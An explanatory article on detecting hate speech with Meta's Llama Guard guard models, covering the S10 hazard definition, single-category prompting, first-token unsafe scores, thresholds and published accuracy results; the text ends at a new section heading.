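# How Llama Guard Detects Hate Speech: Hazard Categories, First-Token Scores and Thresholds

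## What Llama Guard is and how its accuracy is measured

Llama Guard is a family of language models that Meta trained to label messages to and from a chatbot as safe or unsafe, based on a written list of hazards that includes hate. A language model trained to classify another model's inputs or outputs is called a guard model. Detecting hate speech with Llama Guard means asking it only about hate, taking a numerical score from its answer, and deciding how high that score must be for a message to count as hateful.

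### Prompts and responses

A chat system can send a guard model the user's message before the chatbot answers (input filtering), or the chatbot's reply before the user sees it (output filtering). According to Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA reproduces, input filtering catches unsafe content earlier, while output filtering gives the chatbot a chance to answer a bad request harmlessly. The card also reports that in some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but also raised the refusal rate more. Meta's *Llama Protections* generally recommends checking everything in both directions.

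The two jobs can give different verdicts on the same conversation. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the first model, gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo. Prompt classification, which judges the user's message, should return "safe" because the question is harmless. Response classification, which judges the reply, should return "unsafe" because the reply encourages a crime. The reverse could happen with hate speech if a user asks for jokes that demean immigrants and the chatbot declines. The same model does both jobs, with a differently worded instruction for each. For prompt classification, the developer also has to leave the chatbot's reply out of the input, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

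Llama Guard outputs its verdict as text. Language models process and generate text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words; the Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000. To choose the next token, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If "unsafe" had a logit of 3, "safe" a logit of 1, and every other token a logit too low to matter, "unsafe" would have a probability of e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 0.88.

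The first word of Llama Guard's verdict should be "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the hazards involved. Meta counts only 20 of the model's 128,000 tokens as needed to give these verdicts, according to the model card on the page of its *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), and it removed the rest from the last layer of a version meant for phones. The unsafe score is the probability that the first word is "unsafe" rather than "safe". A threshold is the unsafe score above which a system flags a message.

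### The Llama Guard family

Meta published the first Llama Guard in December 2023. Earlier tools for moderating online posts, such as Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation API, enforced a fixed policy and did not distinguish between user and assistant messages. Inan and colleagues wanted a model that developers could download and use with their own rules. They started from Llama 2 7B, the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

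Llama Guard's training data began with prompts, the opening user messages from conversations that the AI company Anthropic had collected for harmlessness research. One of Meta's own models wrote responses, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, which normally attacks the company's models to find weaknesses, then labelled both the prompts and the responses. This produced a small dataset of 13,997 prompts, each with a response, and Meta used a quarter of it for testing. Violence and hate shared a single category at this stage, which contained 1,750 of the prompts and 1,909 of the responses.

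Llama Guard 2 followed in 2024, alongside Llama 3, according to the AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety at Meta*. Llama Guard 3 comes in two main sizes. Meta released the 8B model, which covers eight languages, with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The 1B model came with Llama 3.2 that September and costs less to run. Meta also compressed the 1B model to 440 megabytes, which *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) reports is small enough to run on the processor of an ordinary Android phone.

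Llama Guard 4, released on April 29, 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025), has 12 billion parameters and takes images as well as text. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, a chat model whose layers each combine one shared component with sixteen specialised ones. Meta removed the specialised components and trained the remaining model on data from the Llama Guard 3 models plus some new material.

Meta does not appear to have released a successor to Llama Guard 4. The model's page in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* calls it "our latest safeguard model", and *PGuard* (2026), a November paper that proposes a rival system, still uses it as the Meta baseline. Meta's newer chat models belong to a different family, Muse. The model card for one of them, in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, recommends that developers add guardrails, but the release includes no guard model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most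 Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), from October, mentions extra safety training for the chat model but no separate guard model.

Other organizations have released similar models. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems for supervising language models, includes Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, IBM's Granite Guardian, WildGuard from the research institute AllenAI, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard. Much the same models appear in *Opir* (2026) and in the tests that Wu, Chen and colleagues report in *TRACE* (2026). These papers are better evidence of which models researchers compare against than of which ones companies use in their products, because usage figures are hard to find.

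Some of these models are closely related to Llama Guard. NVIDIA built its own on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, according to NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*. Others depart from the safe-or-unsafe verdict. Alibaba's Qwen team gave Qwen3Guard a third label, "Controversial", which an operator can count as either safe or unsafe. Shieldstral, a 3B model that the French company Mistral released in August 2026, takes its policy as a yes-or-no question in ordinary language. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, it then computes a score from the logits of "yes" and "no", much as users of Llama Guard do with "safe" and "unsafe".

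### Measures of accuracy

Suppose 1,000 messages go through a guard model, and people have already agreed that 100 of them are hateful. The numbers below are invented.

| | Model flags it | Model lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not hateful | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The model is right about 935 messages, or 93.5 percent. That sounds good until one notices that a model which flagged nothing at all would be right about 90 percent. Researchers therefore mostly report other measures:

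- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are hateful: 80 / 125 = 0.64.
- Recall is the share of hateful messages that the model flags: 80 / 100 = 0.80.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.71. It is a harmonic mean, so a model cannot make up for terrible recall with perfect precision, or the other way round.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the model flags anyway: 45 / 900 = 0.05.

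All four depend on the threshold, which determines which messages count as flagged in the table. Lowering the threshold moves messages from the right-hand column to the left. Recall and the false positive rate then rise or stay the same, while precision usually falls.

The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, summarizes accuracy across all thresholds, so it doesn't require choosing one. Computing it means lowering the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom, recording precision and recall at each step, plotting the pairs as a curve and measuring the area beneath it. A model that scores every hateful message higher than every harmless one has an AUPRC of 1. Random scores would give about 0.10 on the invented messages, because that is the share of them that are hateful.

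AUPRC requires a score for each message. Inan and colleagues could not calculate it for GPT-4 or Microsoft's Azure moderation service because neither gave them a probability, so they used precision, recall and F1 for those comparisons. AUPRC also depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every unsafe score would leave AUPRC unchanged, but a system with its threshold at 0.5 would stop flagging anything. A high AUPRC therefore means that a good threshold probably exists, but it is not evidence that 0.5 is that threshold.

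### Meta's results for Llama Guard 3 8B

The model card on the page of Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) gives results from Meta's internal test of English responses. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 0.939, precision of 0.947, recall of 0.931, AUPRC of 0.985 and a false positive rate of 0.040. Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 0.877 and flagged harmless responses about twice as often, with a false positive rate of 0.081. GPT-4, working from a written description of the hazards, had an F1 of 0.805 and a false positive rate of 0.152.

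That F1 depends heavily on the share of unsafe messages in the test. Meta's precision, recall and false positive rate imply that roughly 43 percent of the test responses were unsafe. For a model with the same recall and false positive rate, precision would drop to 0.72 and F1 to 0.81 on the invented sample above, where a tenth of the messages are hateful. If only one message in a hundred were hateful, precision would be 0.19, and about four flags in five would be mistakes. Recall and the false positive rate vary less between settings than F1 does, at least when the messages are of a similar kind.

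Meta gives a second reason for caution in the same card. Each guard model follows its own policy, so it should be expected to do better on a test that shares that policy. In the first Llama Guard paper, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.945 on Meta's own test prompts, compared with 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation tool. The lead disappeared on OpenAI's dataset, where Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's tool 0.856, even though Inan and colleagues had put OpenAI's categories into Llama Guard's input. Adding a few worked examples for each category raised Llama Guard's score to 0.872, so some of the advantage of sharing a test's policy seems to come from the instructions the model is given.

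Meta's own later results are much worse. On an in-house test that gives 13 hazards equal weight, Llama Guard 4 caught 69 percent of unsafe English responses, with a false positive rate of 11 percent. Meta reports that its recall is 4 points higher than Llama Guard 3 8B's and its false positive rate 3 points lower. Llama Guard 3 8B therefore had a recall of roughly 65 percent and a false positive rate of roughly 14 percent on this test, compared with 93 and 4 percent on the 2024 test.

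Outside tests give similar results. *RealGuard* (2026) reports response F1 for Llama Guard 3 8B on five public datasets, ranging from 0.45 on SafeRLHF to 0.90 on XSTest, with a weighted average of 0.65. SafeRLHF is hard for other guard models too, but Qwen3Guard's 8B model, in its strict setting, scores 0.71 on it. Wu and colleagues, whose unsafe prompts include ones disguised by ten kinds of attack, measured an F1 of 0.65 on English responses. It is difficult to tell from these figures how much of the drop from 0.939 comes from differing policies and how much from harder messages or a different share of unsafe ones.

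The overall scores also pool many hazards, so a model can be strong on average but weaker on hate. Inan and colleagues broke down the first Llama Guard's results by category. The combined violence and hate category had an AUPRC of 0.857 for prompts and 0.835 for responses, below the overall 0.945 and 0.953. Part of that gap probably comes from stricter scoring. In a single-category test, a message that is unsafe for some other reason counts as a negative, so flagging it lowers the model's score.

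## The hazard taxonomy and its definition of hate

A guard model needs a set of harm categories and rules for deciding when a message in each category counts as harmful. Inan and colleagues call the categories a taxonomy and the rules guidelines. Two companies can both have a category called "Hate" and still disagree about a joke, because one bans insults and the other bans only calls for discrimination. Llama Guard receives both the categories and the rules in a numbered list, with a description under each heading. People usually call this whole text the hazard taxonomy.

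### From "Violence and Hate" to S10

The first Llama Guard had six categories: Violence and Hate, Criminal Planning, Sexual Content, Suicide and Self-Harm, Guns and Illegal Weapons, and Regulated or Controlled Substances. Violence and Hate covered anything that encouraged violence or helped people plan it, whether or not it involved hatred. It also covered statements that advocated discrimination, used slurs, or voiced hateful sentiments toward people because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability. All of this shared one code, so an operator could not tell from the code whether the content was violent or hateful. The combined category also caused trouble in testing, because OpenAI's dataset has separate labels for hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence, and Inan and colleagues note that Llama Guard did not distinguish between them.

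Llama Guard's developers offered their list of hazards as a sample because no standard existed. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that grew out of a project to measure the speed of AI hardware and software, was starting to write one. It set up an AI safety working group at the end of 2023, and the group published its first taxonomy in April 2024. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few authors did most of the work over ten weeks, with comments from the wider group at weekly meetings. They reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and interviewed 12 experts from civil society. They gave priority to hazards that most countries treat as crimes, or that pose heightened risks to society or to individuals. The final list had 13 hazards, including hate as a separate category.

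Meta was involved from the start. Several of its employees co-wrote the MLCommons paper, and two of them, Brian Fuller and Davide Testuggine, had also co-written the first Llama Guard paper. AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) describes how MLCommons used a version of Llama Guard, adapted to the new categories, to grade the chatbots in its trial benchmark. Human annotators checked 1,320 of the model's labels and agreed with 87 percent of its "safe" labels but only 54 percent of its "unsafe" ones.

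Llama Guard 3 adopted the 13 hazards in a different order, and Meta added one more:

| Code | Category | Code | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Violent Crimes | S8 | Intellectual Property |
| S2 | Non-Violent Crimes | S9 | Indiscriminate Weapons |
| S3 | Sex-Related Crimes | S10 | Hate |
| S4 | Child Sexual Exploitation | S11 | Suicide & Self-Harm |
| S5 | Defamation | S12 | Sexual Content |
| S6 | Specialized Advice | S13 | Elections |
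| S7 | Privacy | S14 | Code Interpreter Abuse |

The 8B model has all 14 categories, and the 1B model has all but S14, which covers attacks on the tool that lets a chatbot run code.

### The wording of S10

Meta defines S10 as "Responses that demean or dehumanize people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". It lists eleven such characteristics: race, colour, ethnicity, national origin, caste, religious affiliation, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious disease. A message therefore falls under S10 only if it demeans or dehumanizes people because of at least one of these characteristics.

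Meta's model card does not define "demean" or "dehumanize", but the glossary in the MLCommons paper by Vidgen and colleagues does. To demean people is to ridicule, insult or condemn them. To dehumanize them is to suggest, openly or by implication, that they are subhuman or like animals. Including "condemn" makes the category wider than it first appears. A sermon about the wickedness of gay people condemns them, though it contains no joke and perhaps no insult.

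The definition also requires that the target be people, which narrows it further. "Islam is a false religion" attacks a belief, while "Muslims are stupid" attacks the people who hold it, and only the second clearly meets the definition. The same distinction applies to criticism of a government and criticism of the population it governs. Many real posts shift from one kind of target to the other within a sentence.

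The list of reasons in S10 is closed, because Meta introduces it with "i.e." By contrast, the examples in S1 and S2 begin with "ex:", as did the list of characteristics in the 2023 definition. Taken literally, S10 does not cover abuse about people's age, immigration status, pregnancy, weight or social class.

Some of these gaps may be accidental. Vidgen and colleagues include the elderly and pregnant people among the groups protected by the hate category in their main table of hazards, but the list in their glossary omits age and pregnancy. Meta's eleven characteristics match the glossary exactly, so Meta may have copied that list without deciding to exclude elderly people.

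Immigration status matters more in practice because immigrants are a common target. Much of the abuse they receive falls under national origin, ethnicity or race anyway. "Mexicans are animals" is clearly S10, but "Immigrants are animals" names no nationality, so a literal reading of the definition could allow it, though MLCommons and Meta are very unlikely to want that. The model's measured recall for hate speech against immigrants is better evidence of how it classifies such posts than the definition's wording is.

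It is also unclear how much a detail like "i.e." affects a language model. Llama Guard learned from labelled examples and does not follow the definition word for word. Meta reports that the English training data for Llama Guard 3 includes the data from the first Llama Guard, which Meta's red team labelled when the category still included slurs and calls for discrimination. If Meta kept the old labels, what Llama Guard 3 classifies as hate probably falls somewhere between the two definitions.

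Meta published a second definition of S10 in its prompt documentation, which tells developers they can describe the category as content that is "hateful toward people" because of the same eleven characteristics. A further sentence prohibits content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes", without tying the stereotypes to any characteristic, so a joke about greedy lawyers would be prohibited too. In the shortest version of the prompt, the whole entry is "S10: Hate.", so the meaning of "hate" depends entirely on the model's training. Researchers who report using S10 could have used any of these three texts.

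### Responses and posts

Both full definitions concern what a chatbot writes. S10 begins with the word "Responses", and the version in the prompt documentation states what AI models should not create. This focus on output is normal for the field. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), an audit of 17 safety taxonomies, sorts categories by whether they concern the model's output or the user's intent or state. It classes both S10 and the hate category in Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety as output categories.

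However, people who want to detect hate speech often give Llama Guard posts that people wrote. For most of these posts, "responses" in the definition can be read as "messages" without changing anything important, because an insult aimed at Sikhs, for example, demeans them whether a person or a model wrote it.

Requests for hateful content are harder to classify because the definition of hate does not mention them. A user who types "Give me ten insults for disabled people" is asking for insults but has not written any. MLCommons does not have to classify such requests, because it grades only the chatbot's reply and uses the user's message as context. Llama Guard's prompt classification applies the same categories to the user's message, so the model has to treat a request for hate as a kind of hate.

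### Hard cases

The posts below are invented, but moderators will recognise the types.

"Someone should shoot every Hindu in this town" encourages a violent crime, so it belongs in S1, where Meta's examples include genocide and hate-motivated violent crimes. It also belongs in S10 if a call to kill people counts as condemning them. Vidgen and colleagues listed mass violence and murder as subcategories of hate. They also tried to make each test prompt fit exactly one category, but acknowledged that violent hate speech could fit two. Llama Guard can give both codes if its prompt includes the full list of categories. If the prompt includes only S10, a model that applied the wording literally might label a death threat safe because it contained no insult.

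Suppose an anonymous letter tells a Jewish family, "Leave our street or you will regret it." The letter seems to fit best under S2 (non-violent crimes), since Meta's examples for that category include threats, intimidation and hate-motivated offences. The fit is imperfect because S2 covers content that enables, encourages or endorses a crime, and a threat is more a crime in itself than an endorsement of one. Presumably Meta meant to include threats anyway. S10 (hate) is a worse fit, because the letter neither insults the family nor mentions religion. A police officer who knew the family was Jewish might well call the letter a hate crime, but a classifier could not infer that from the text alone.

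Meta's one-sentence definition of hate doesn't mention calls for discrimination. "Landlords should refuse to rent to Muslims" was plainly a violation under the 2023 definition, and Vidgen and colleagues had a subcategory for social, political and economic exclusion. Under Meta's version, the post counts only if urging people to shut Muslims out is a way of demeaning them. It may not fall under S2 either, because the MLCommons paper leaves out acts that usually lead only to civil penalties, and housing discrimination is often a civil matter.

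Many posts repeat hateful language to object to it. "A man on the bus called my sister a [slur] and nobody said a word" demeans no one, so it should be safe under S10. The 2023 definition suggests it is unsafe, because that definition included statements that contain slurs. A model trained partly on the older labels might therefore flag the post for the slur, even though the post objects to it.

A reclaimed slur looks much the same in text as a hateful one. When a gay man greets his friends with a word that others use against them, he is not ridiculing or condemning anybody, though the same word from a stranger would be an insult. S10 has no rule about who is speaking, which is understandable because Meta and MLCommons had chatbots in mind, and a chatbot has no group identity of its own. In human posts, who is speaking can decide whether a slur is hateful, and the text often doesn't include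 that information.

"Police officers are pigs" compares people to animals, which the glossary treats as dehumanization, but S10 does not apply because profession is not on its list of protected characteristics. Vidgen and colleagues explicitly exclude profession, along with political affiliation and criminal history, and they mention police officers by name. It is harder to decide whether S10 applies when an unprotected label stands in for a protected group. Vidgen and colleagues also list terrorists as a group the category does not cover, but in "We don't want terrorists praying on our street" the word almost certainly means Muslims.

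Several of these problems arise when a post falsely claims, "Immigrants commit most of the crime in this city." S10 has no test for truth. S5 (Defamation) covers false statements, but only those that damage the reputation of a living person, not a group, and S13 covers only falsehoods about elections. The post is therefore unsafe only if it counts as demeaning under S10 and immigration status counts as national origin. It arguably demeans immigrants by accusing the whole group of criminality, but immigration status may not count as national origin. Under the definition in Meta's prompt documentation, the same post is a negative stereotype and clearly unsafe.

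### What MLCommons changed

MLCommons published a fuller standard with version 1.0 of its benchmark, which it named AILuminate. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard. The one-sentence definition of hate is almost word for word the same on MLCommons' web pages for version 0.5 (*Benchmark for general purpose AI chat model*) and version 1.0 (*Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*), but the material around it changed.

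| | Act | Characteristics | Explicitly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inan and colleagues, first Llama Guard | Encouraging violence, advocating discrimination, using slurs, voicing hateful sentiments | Open list of eight | Nothing specific to hate |
| Vidgen and colleagues, version 0.5 | Demeaning or dehumanizing, with subcategories for physical harm, emotional harm and exclusion | Open list in the hazard table, with age and pregnancy; eleven in the glossary | Abuse over profession, politics or criminal history |
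| Meta, S10 in Llama Guard 3 | Demeaning or dehumanizing | Closed list of eleven | Nothing specific to hate |
| Ghosh and colleagues, version 1.0 | Demeaning or dehumanizing | None named in the definition | Abuse over profession, politics or criminal history; fiction; educational and documentary content |

In version 0.5, MLCommons explained its choice of characteristics by citing anti-discrimination law in the United States, California and Western Europe. Ghosh and colleagues replace that explanation with a description of what an acceptable response may do and what an unacceptable one does. They also give annotators rules for difficult cases. A character in a story may say things the chatbot could not say in its own voice. A chatbot may discuss hateful views from history, as long as it treats the victims with respect. If a response is truly ambiguous, annotators should assume it is benign.

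These MLCommons rules would help with some of the hard cases, especially quoted insults. But they are what Inan and colleagues call guidelines, and Meta's description of S10 includes none of them. A developer who uses the standard text therefore gives Llama Guard the MLCommons category without the rules for applying it.

The boundary between hate and violence also changed. Ghosh and colleagues list hate-motivated offences under both violent and non-violent crimes, while the version 0.5 hazard table had put mass violence and murder under hate as well. Meta had made the same change by July 2024, eight months before their paper. The two lists have diverged in other ways. MLCommons folded elections into specialized advice, leaving 12 hazards, whereas Llama Guard 3 gives them a separate category. The 2026 audit gives a single definition of S10 for Llama Guard 3 and 4, so Meta does not seem to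 have revised it since.

Annotators for the MLCommons benchmark do not have to decide which category a response violates, only whether it is unacceptable under any of them. A death threat against Hindus fails the benchmark whether it belongs in S1, S2 or S10, so MLCommons could leave the borders between categories vague. Those borders matter to someone who uses Llama Guard to check for S10 alone, because the results leave out any hateful content that falls under another category.

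### The case for a shared list

Guard models tend to do best on tests that share their policy, so a common taxonomy would make them easier to compare. Meta hopes that Llama Guard's use of the MLCommons list will encourage other developers to adopt it. Ghosh and colleagues describe a broader goal for MLCommons, which is to give companies, academics and regulators a common language for minimum safety requirements that is simple enough for people to use.

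Vidgen and colleagues compared their taxonomy with 17 others and found that developers used the names "Hateful content", "Derogatory" and "Identity attacks" for much the same thing. Some taxonomies had categories as broad as "Illegal activities", which make test results hard to interpret.

Other researchers have begun to use the MLCommons list, but categories with the same name can cover different content in their work. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, translates the labels of several older datasets into MLCommons categories to make results comparable. It puts one dataset's label for insults under Hate, although the MLCommons definition counts an insult as hate only if it concerns a protected characteristic. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) uses AILuminate as a public reference for a small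 classifier, then merges hate with defamation so that each class has enough training examples. The paper acknowledges that the mapping loses information. The results that all three systems would report for "hate" would therefore measure somewhat different things.

Inan and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that even if two taxonomies matched perfectly, the policies behind them could still differ in what they allow.

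Developers also cannot download the system that follows the standard most closely, because MLCommons keeps its details secret. That is reasonable for a benchmark. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the secrecy is meant to stop anyone from using the system as a guard model and earning a perfect grade without being perfectly safe. The system is a group of models, some with extra training for the benchmark. MLCommons no longer relies on Llama Guard as its only grader, partly because a single off-the-shelf model could favour its own developer's systems.

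### The case against

The main objection is that no single list can fit every platform's rules. A forum for nurses may want to ban abuse of nurses, which the MLCommons standard permits. A site for pensioners may care a lot about age. A site for religious debate may want to tolerate harsh condemnation of believers that a children's chatbot should never produce. Definitions of hate speech elsewhere vary just as much. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), which assembles definitions from interchangeable parts, contains one that includes social status and ends its list with "other characteristics", which would clearly cover immigrants and the elderly.

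What counts as hazardous also varies by country and language. Vidgen and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for English and set their tests in Western Europe and North America. They tried to rely on international norms, but acknowledged that nobody had yet tested whether the categories work elsewhere. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark with separate datasets for six regions, lists ways content can be culturally inappropriate, including violating regional laws and using words that are innocent in one language but slurs in another.

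When MLCommons extended its benchmark to Hindi, its main suppliers used machine translation and had only a lay understanding of the Hindi-speaking Indian context, according to its *Robust Assessment Standard*. MLCommons therefore commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organization, to write 1,000 prompts about hate with the help of social workers, journalists and psychologists. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the examples. The definition's sentence about demeaning people can stay the same across countries, but whoever writes the examples has to know which words are demeaning in each one.

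MLCommons answers the objection by saying that its list is a minimum. Ghosh and colleagues expect some companies to be stricter. They also let users of the standard drop the hazards that depend on context, currently sexual content and specialized advice. Hate is not one of these, so a platform that follows the standard can prohibit more hate speech than the list does, but not less.

That position seems sensible for a benchmark, which is meant to compare chatbots on equal terms. It is less convincing for a website, whose operator has to answer to particular users and laws. Such an operator would probably do best to treat S10 as a first draft. Meta appears to agree, since it invites developers in its documentation to rewrite the descriptions. The nurses' forum could quickly add profession to the list of characteristics, but it would then need to check that the change affects how the model classifies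 posts.

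## How the model is made to judge hate alone

Llama Guard has no setting for hate, so a developer who wants it to judge hate alone deletes the other hazards from its instructions, which are ordinary text sent with every message. This works only if the model has learned not to flag hazards missing from the instructions, which Meta tried to teach it in training.

### The four parts of the input

Inan and colleagues built the first model's input from four parts, and Meta kept this layout for Llama Guard 3. The task line comes first and names whose messages the model should check, "User" or "Agent". The category list comes second, followed by the conversation, with the speaker's name in front of each message. The output instruction comes last, limiting the verdict to the latest message from the chosen speaker and setting out the two-line format.

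A full-taxonomy prompt lists every hazard category, while a single-category prompt lists only the one of interest. In shortened form, they differ like this:

| Part | Full-taxonomy prompt | Single-category prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Task line | Check the "User" messages against the categories below | The same |
| Category list | S1: Violent Crimes. S2: Non-Violent Crimes. [...] S10: Hate. [...] S13: Elections. | S10: Hate. |
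| Conversation | User: [the post] | The same |
| Output instruction | "safe" or "unsafe", then any codes | The same |

Each entry in the list can be a name alone, as here, or a name with a description. In 2023 the descriptions covered what a chatbot should not do, such as encouraging violence, and what it can do, such as discussing violence. Meta's default descriptions for Llama Guard 3 contain only prohibitions. A developer who wanted to allow posts that quote a slur in order to object to it could add that exception to the S10 entry, though the model might not follow it.

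The prompt is laid out for a chatbot conversation, so anyone who checks social media posts has to label each one as coming from the user or the chatbot. "User" is the simpler choice, because classifying a chatbot's response also requires the message it was answering.

For the 1B model, developers do not have to write the category list by hand. According to Meta's model card, the `categories` option replaces the default list with the developer's own, and `excluded_category_keys` removes categories from the default list by their codes. To leave only hate, a developer could supply a list with one entry or exclude the other twelve codes. Excluding them is probably better for comparing results with other people's, because it should keep Meta's wording of the hate category (S10).

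### Training on incomplete lists

If every training example had come with the same full list of hazard categories, the model could have learned the hazards once and ignored the list. Inan and colleagues therefore varied the list in three ways. Suppose a training message explains how to make methamphetamine and violates only the category for controlled substances.

The first change was to drop a random number of categories that the message did not violate. Sexual content and self-harm might disappear from the list, while the correct answer stayed "unsafe". This trains the model to handle lists of different lengths, but it can't teach it to depend on the list, because removing these categories never changes the answer.

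The second change teaches the model to judge a message only against the categories listed in the prompt. Inan and colleagues removed from the list every category that the message violated and changed the label to "safe". The same drug recipe can then appear in two examples that differ only in the list, labelled "unsafe" in one and "safe" in the other. A single-category prompt relies on this training. If the list contains only S10, the model should label the recipe "safe", which means only that the recipe violates nothing on the list.

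The third change was to shuffle the category numbers and adjust the expected answers to match. If "Violence and Hate" had always been number 1, the model could have memorised the number without using the heading. Shuffling forces it to find the code in the list each time. This also matters for custom lists, because Meta's example of a custom category reuses the code S1, which normally stands for violent crimes.

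Inan and colleagues describe these steps for the first Llama Guard. Meta's card for the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 describes the training data and how Meta shrank the model and trained it on the 8B model's outputs, but not how Meta handled the category list. An option to exclude categories would make little sense without similar training, so Meta probably kept the steps.

### Three ways to get a hate verdict

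A researcher who reports that Llama Guard classified a post as hate could have used any of three methods:

- **First word:** the prompt lists only S10, and the post counts as hate if the verdict begins with "unsafe".
- **S10 label:** the prompt lists every hazard, and the post counts as hate if S10 appears among the codes on the second line.
- **Any unsafe:** the prompt lists every hazard, and the post counts as hate if the verdict is "unsafe" for any reason.

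As an illustration, take the invented message "Pay me by Friday or I'll break your legs." It is violent but has nothing to do with a protected characteristic. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would give these verdicts:

| Method | Verdict | Counted as hate? |
|---|---|---|
| First word | safe | No |
| S10 label | unsafe, S2 | No |
| Any unsafe | unsafe, S2 | Yes, wrongly |

(S2 is the category whose examples include threats. A real model might answer S1, which would not change the last column.)

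The S10-label method handles this message well but can miss posts that are both violent and hateful. If the model labels a call to shoot every Hindu in town only as S1, the post does not count as hate. A single-category prompt leaves out S1, so the model has to judge only whether the post is hateful.

Some evidence suggests that the codes are less reliable than the safe-or-unsafe verdict. *GSPR* (2025), which proposes a rival guard model, reports that Llama Guard 3 8B failed to predict the correct detailed category under the prompt format used in its experiments. The unfamiliar format may have caused this, so the result is little more than a reason to check the codes before relying on them.

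The first-word method gives an unsafe score for hate itself and needs only one token of output. With a full-taxonomy prompt, the probability of "unsafe" covers all the hazards together, so it can't serve as a score for hate. But a full-taxonomy prompt covers 13 hazards in one run, while single-category prompts would need 13 runs.

Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, compared the 1B and 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 with older hate speech detectors. They used category S10 because hazards such as elections and intellectual property are not hate speech. They took the probability of the first token as the score and set the threshold at 0.5. This appears to be the first-word method, because the first token would otherwise have reflected the other hazards too. But they do not say whether S10 was the only category in the prompt, which anyone repeating the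 experiment would need to know.

### Scoring one category at a time

Anyone testing a classifier on hate alone must decide how to treat test messages that are harmful in some other way. In one-versus-all scoring, they count as negatives, so a hate classifier that flags a bomb recipe has made a mistake. In one-versus-benign scoring, the tester removes them, leaving only harmless messages as negatives.

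Suppose a test contains 100 hateful messages, 100 that are violent but not hateful, and 800 harmless ones. In this invented example, a classifier flags 80 of the hateful messages, 60 of the violent ones and 8 of the harmless ones.

| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-versus-all | 0.80 | 80 / 148 = 0.54 | 0.65 |
| One-versus-benign | 0.80 | 80 / 88 = 0.91 | 0.85 |

The classifier is bad at distinguishing hate from violence, but one-versus-benign scoring hides this by leaving out the messages that would reveal it. Inan and colleagues warn that the method can discard hard negatives and give optimistic results. It also raises the share of positives in the test, which raises the AUPRC that random guessing would achieve. In their labelled data, about 12 percent of all prompts fall under Violence and Hate, but removing prompts from the other harmful categories raises this to about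 19 percent.

Meta's researchers scored Llama Guard one-versus-all. They used an easier method for commercial moderation services on tests that did not follow those services' own policies, because the services' fixed category outputs could not easily be matched to Llama Guard's categories. On Violence and Hate, Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.857 for prompts and 0.835 for responses, compared with 0.666 and 0.725 for OpenAI's moderation tool and 0.578 and 0.558 for Google's Perspective API. The easier method should have helped the commercial tools, so it can't explain Llama Guard's lead, but the test's use of Meta's own policy may well explain part of it.

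### A comparison on HateCheck

Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, scored the same model by two of the three methods. They ran Llama Guard 3 8B with Meta's prompt format on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test posts published in 2021. The 2,563 hateful posts each attack one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. A weak classifier might wrongly label the rest as hate, since they include reclaimed slurs and replies that condemn hate speech.

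| | Any unsafe | S10 label |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.936 | 0.887 |
| Recall | 0.901 | 0.807 |
| Hateful posts missed | 253 | 494 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 61 | 31 |

The model therefore called 241 hateful posts unsafe without giving them S10, the code for hate. Some of these may be threats that it labeled as violent crimes. Requiring S10 halved the false alarms, but it removed only 30 of them and missed those 241 hateful posts.

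HateCheck is an unusually easy test for the method of counting any unsafe verdict as hate, which this result seems to favour. Nearly all its posts are about hate or things that resemble it, so few contain other harms, such as drug recipes or debt threats, that the model would correctly flag as unsafe but the researcher would wrongly count as hate. The effect is much like one-versus-benign scoring. The method would produce more false alarms on a real platform, and how many more would depend on what else people post there. Willats and colleagues did not report results for a single-category prompt, which might have recovered some of the 241 posts without those extra false alarms.

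OpenAI's moderation tool did better than either version, with an F1 of 0.996 when Willats and colleagues counted only its two hate categories.

### Changing the policy

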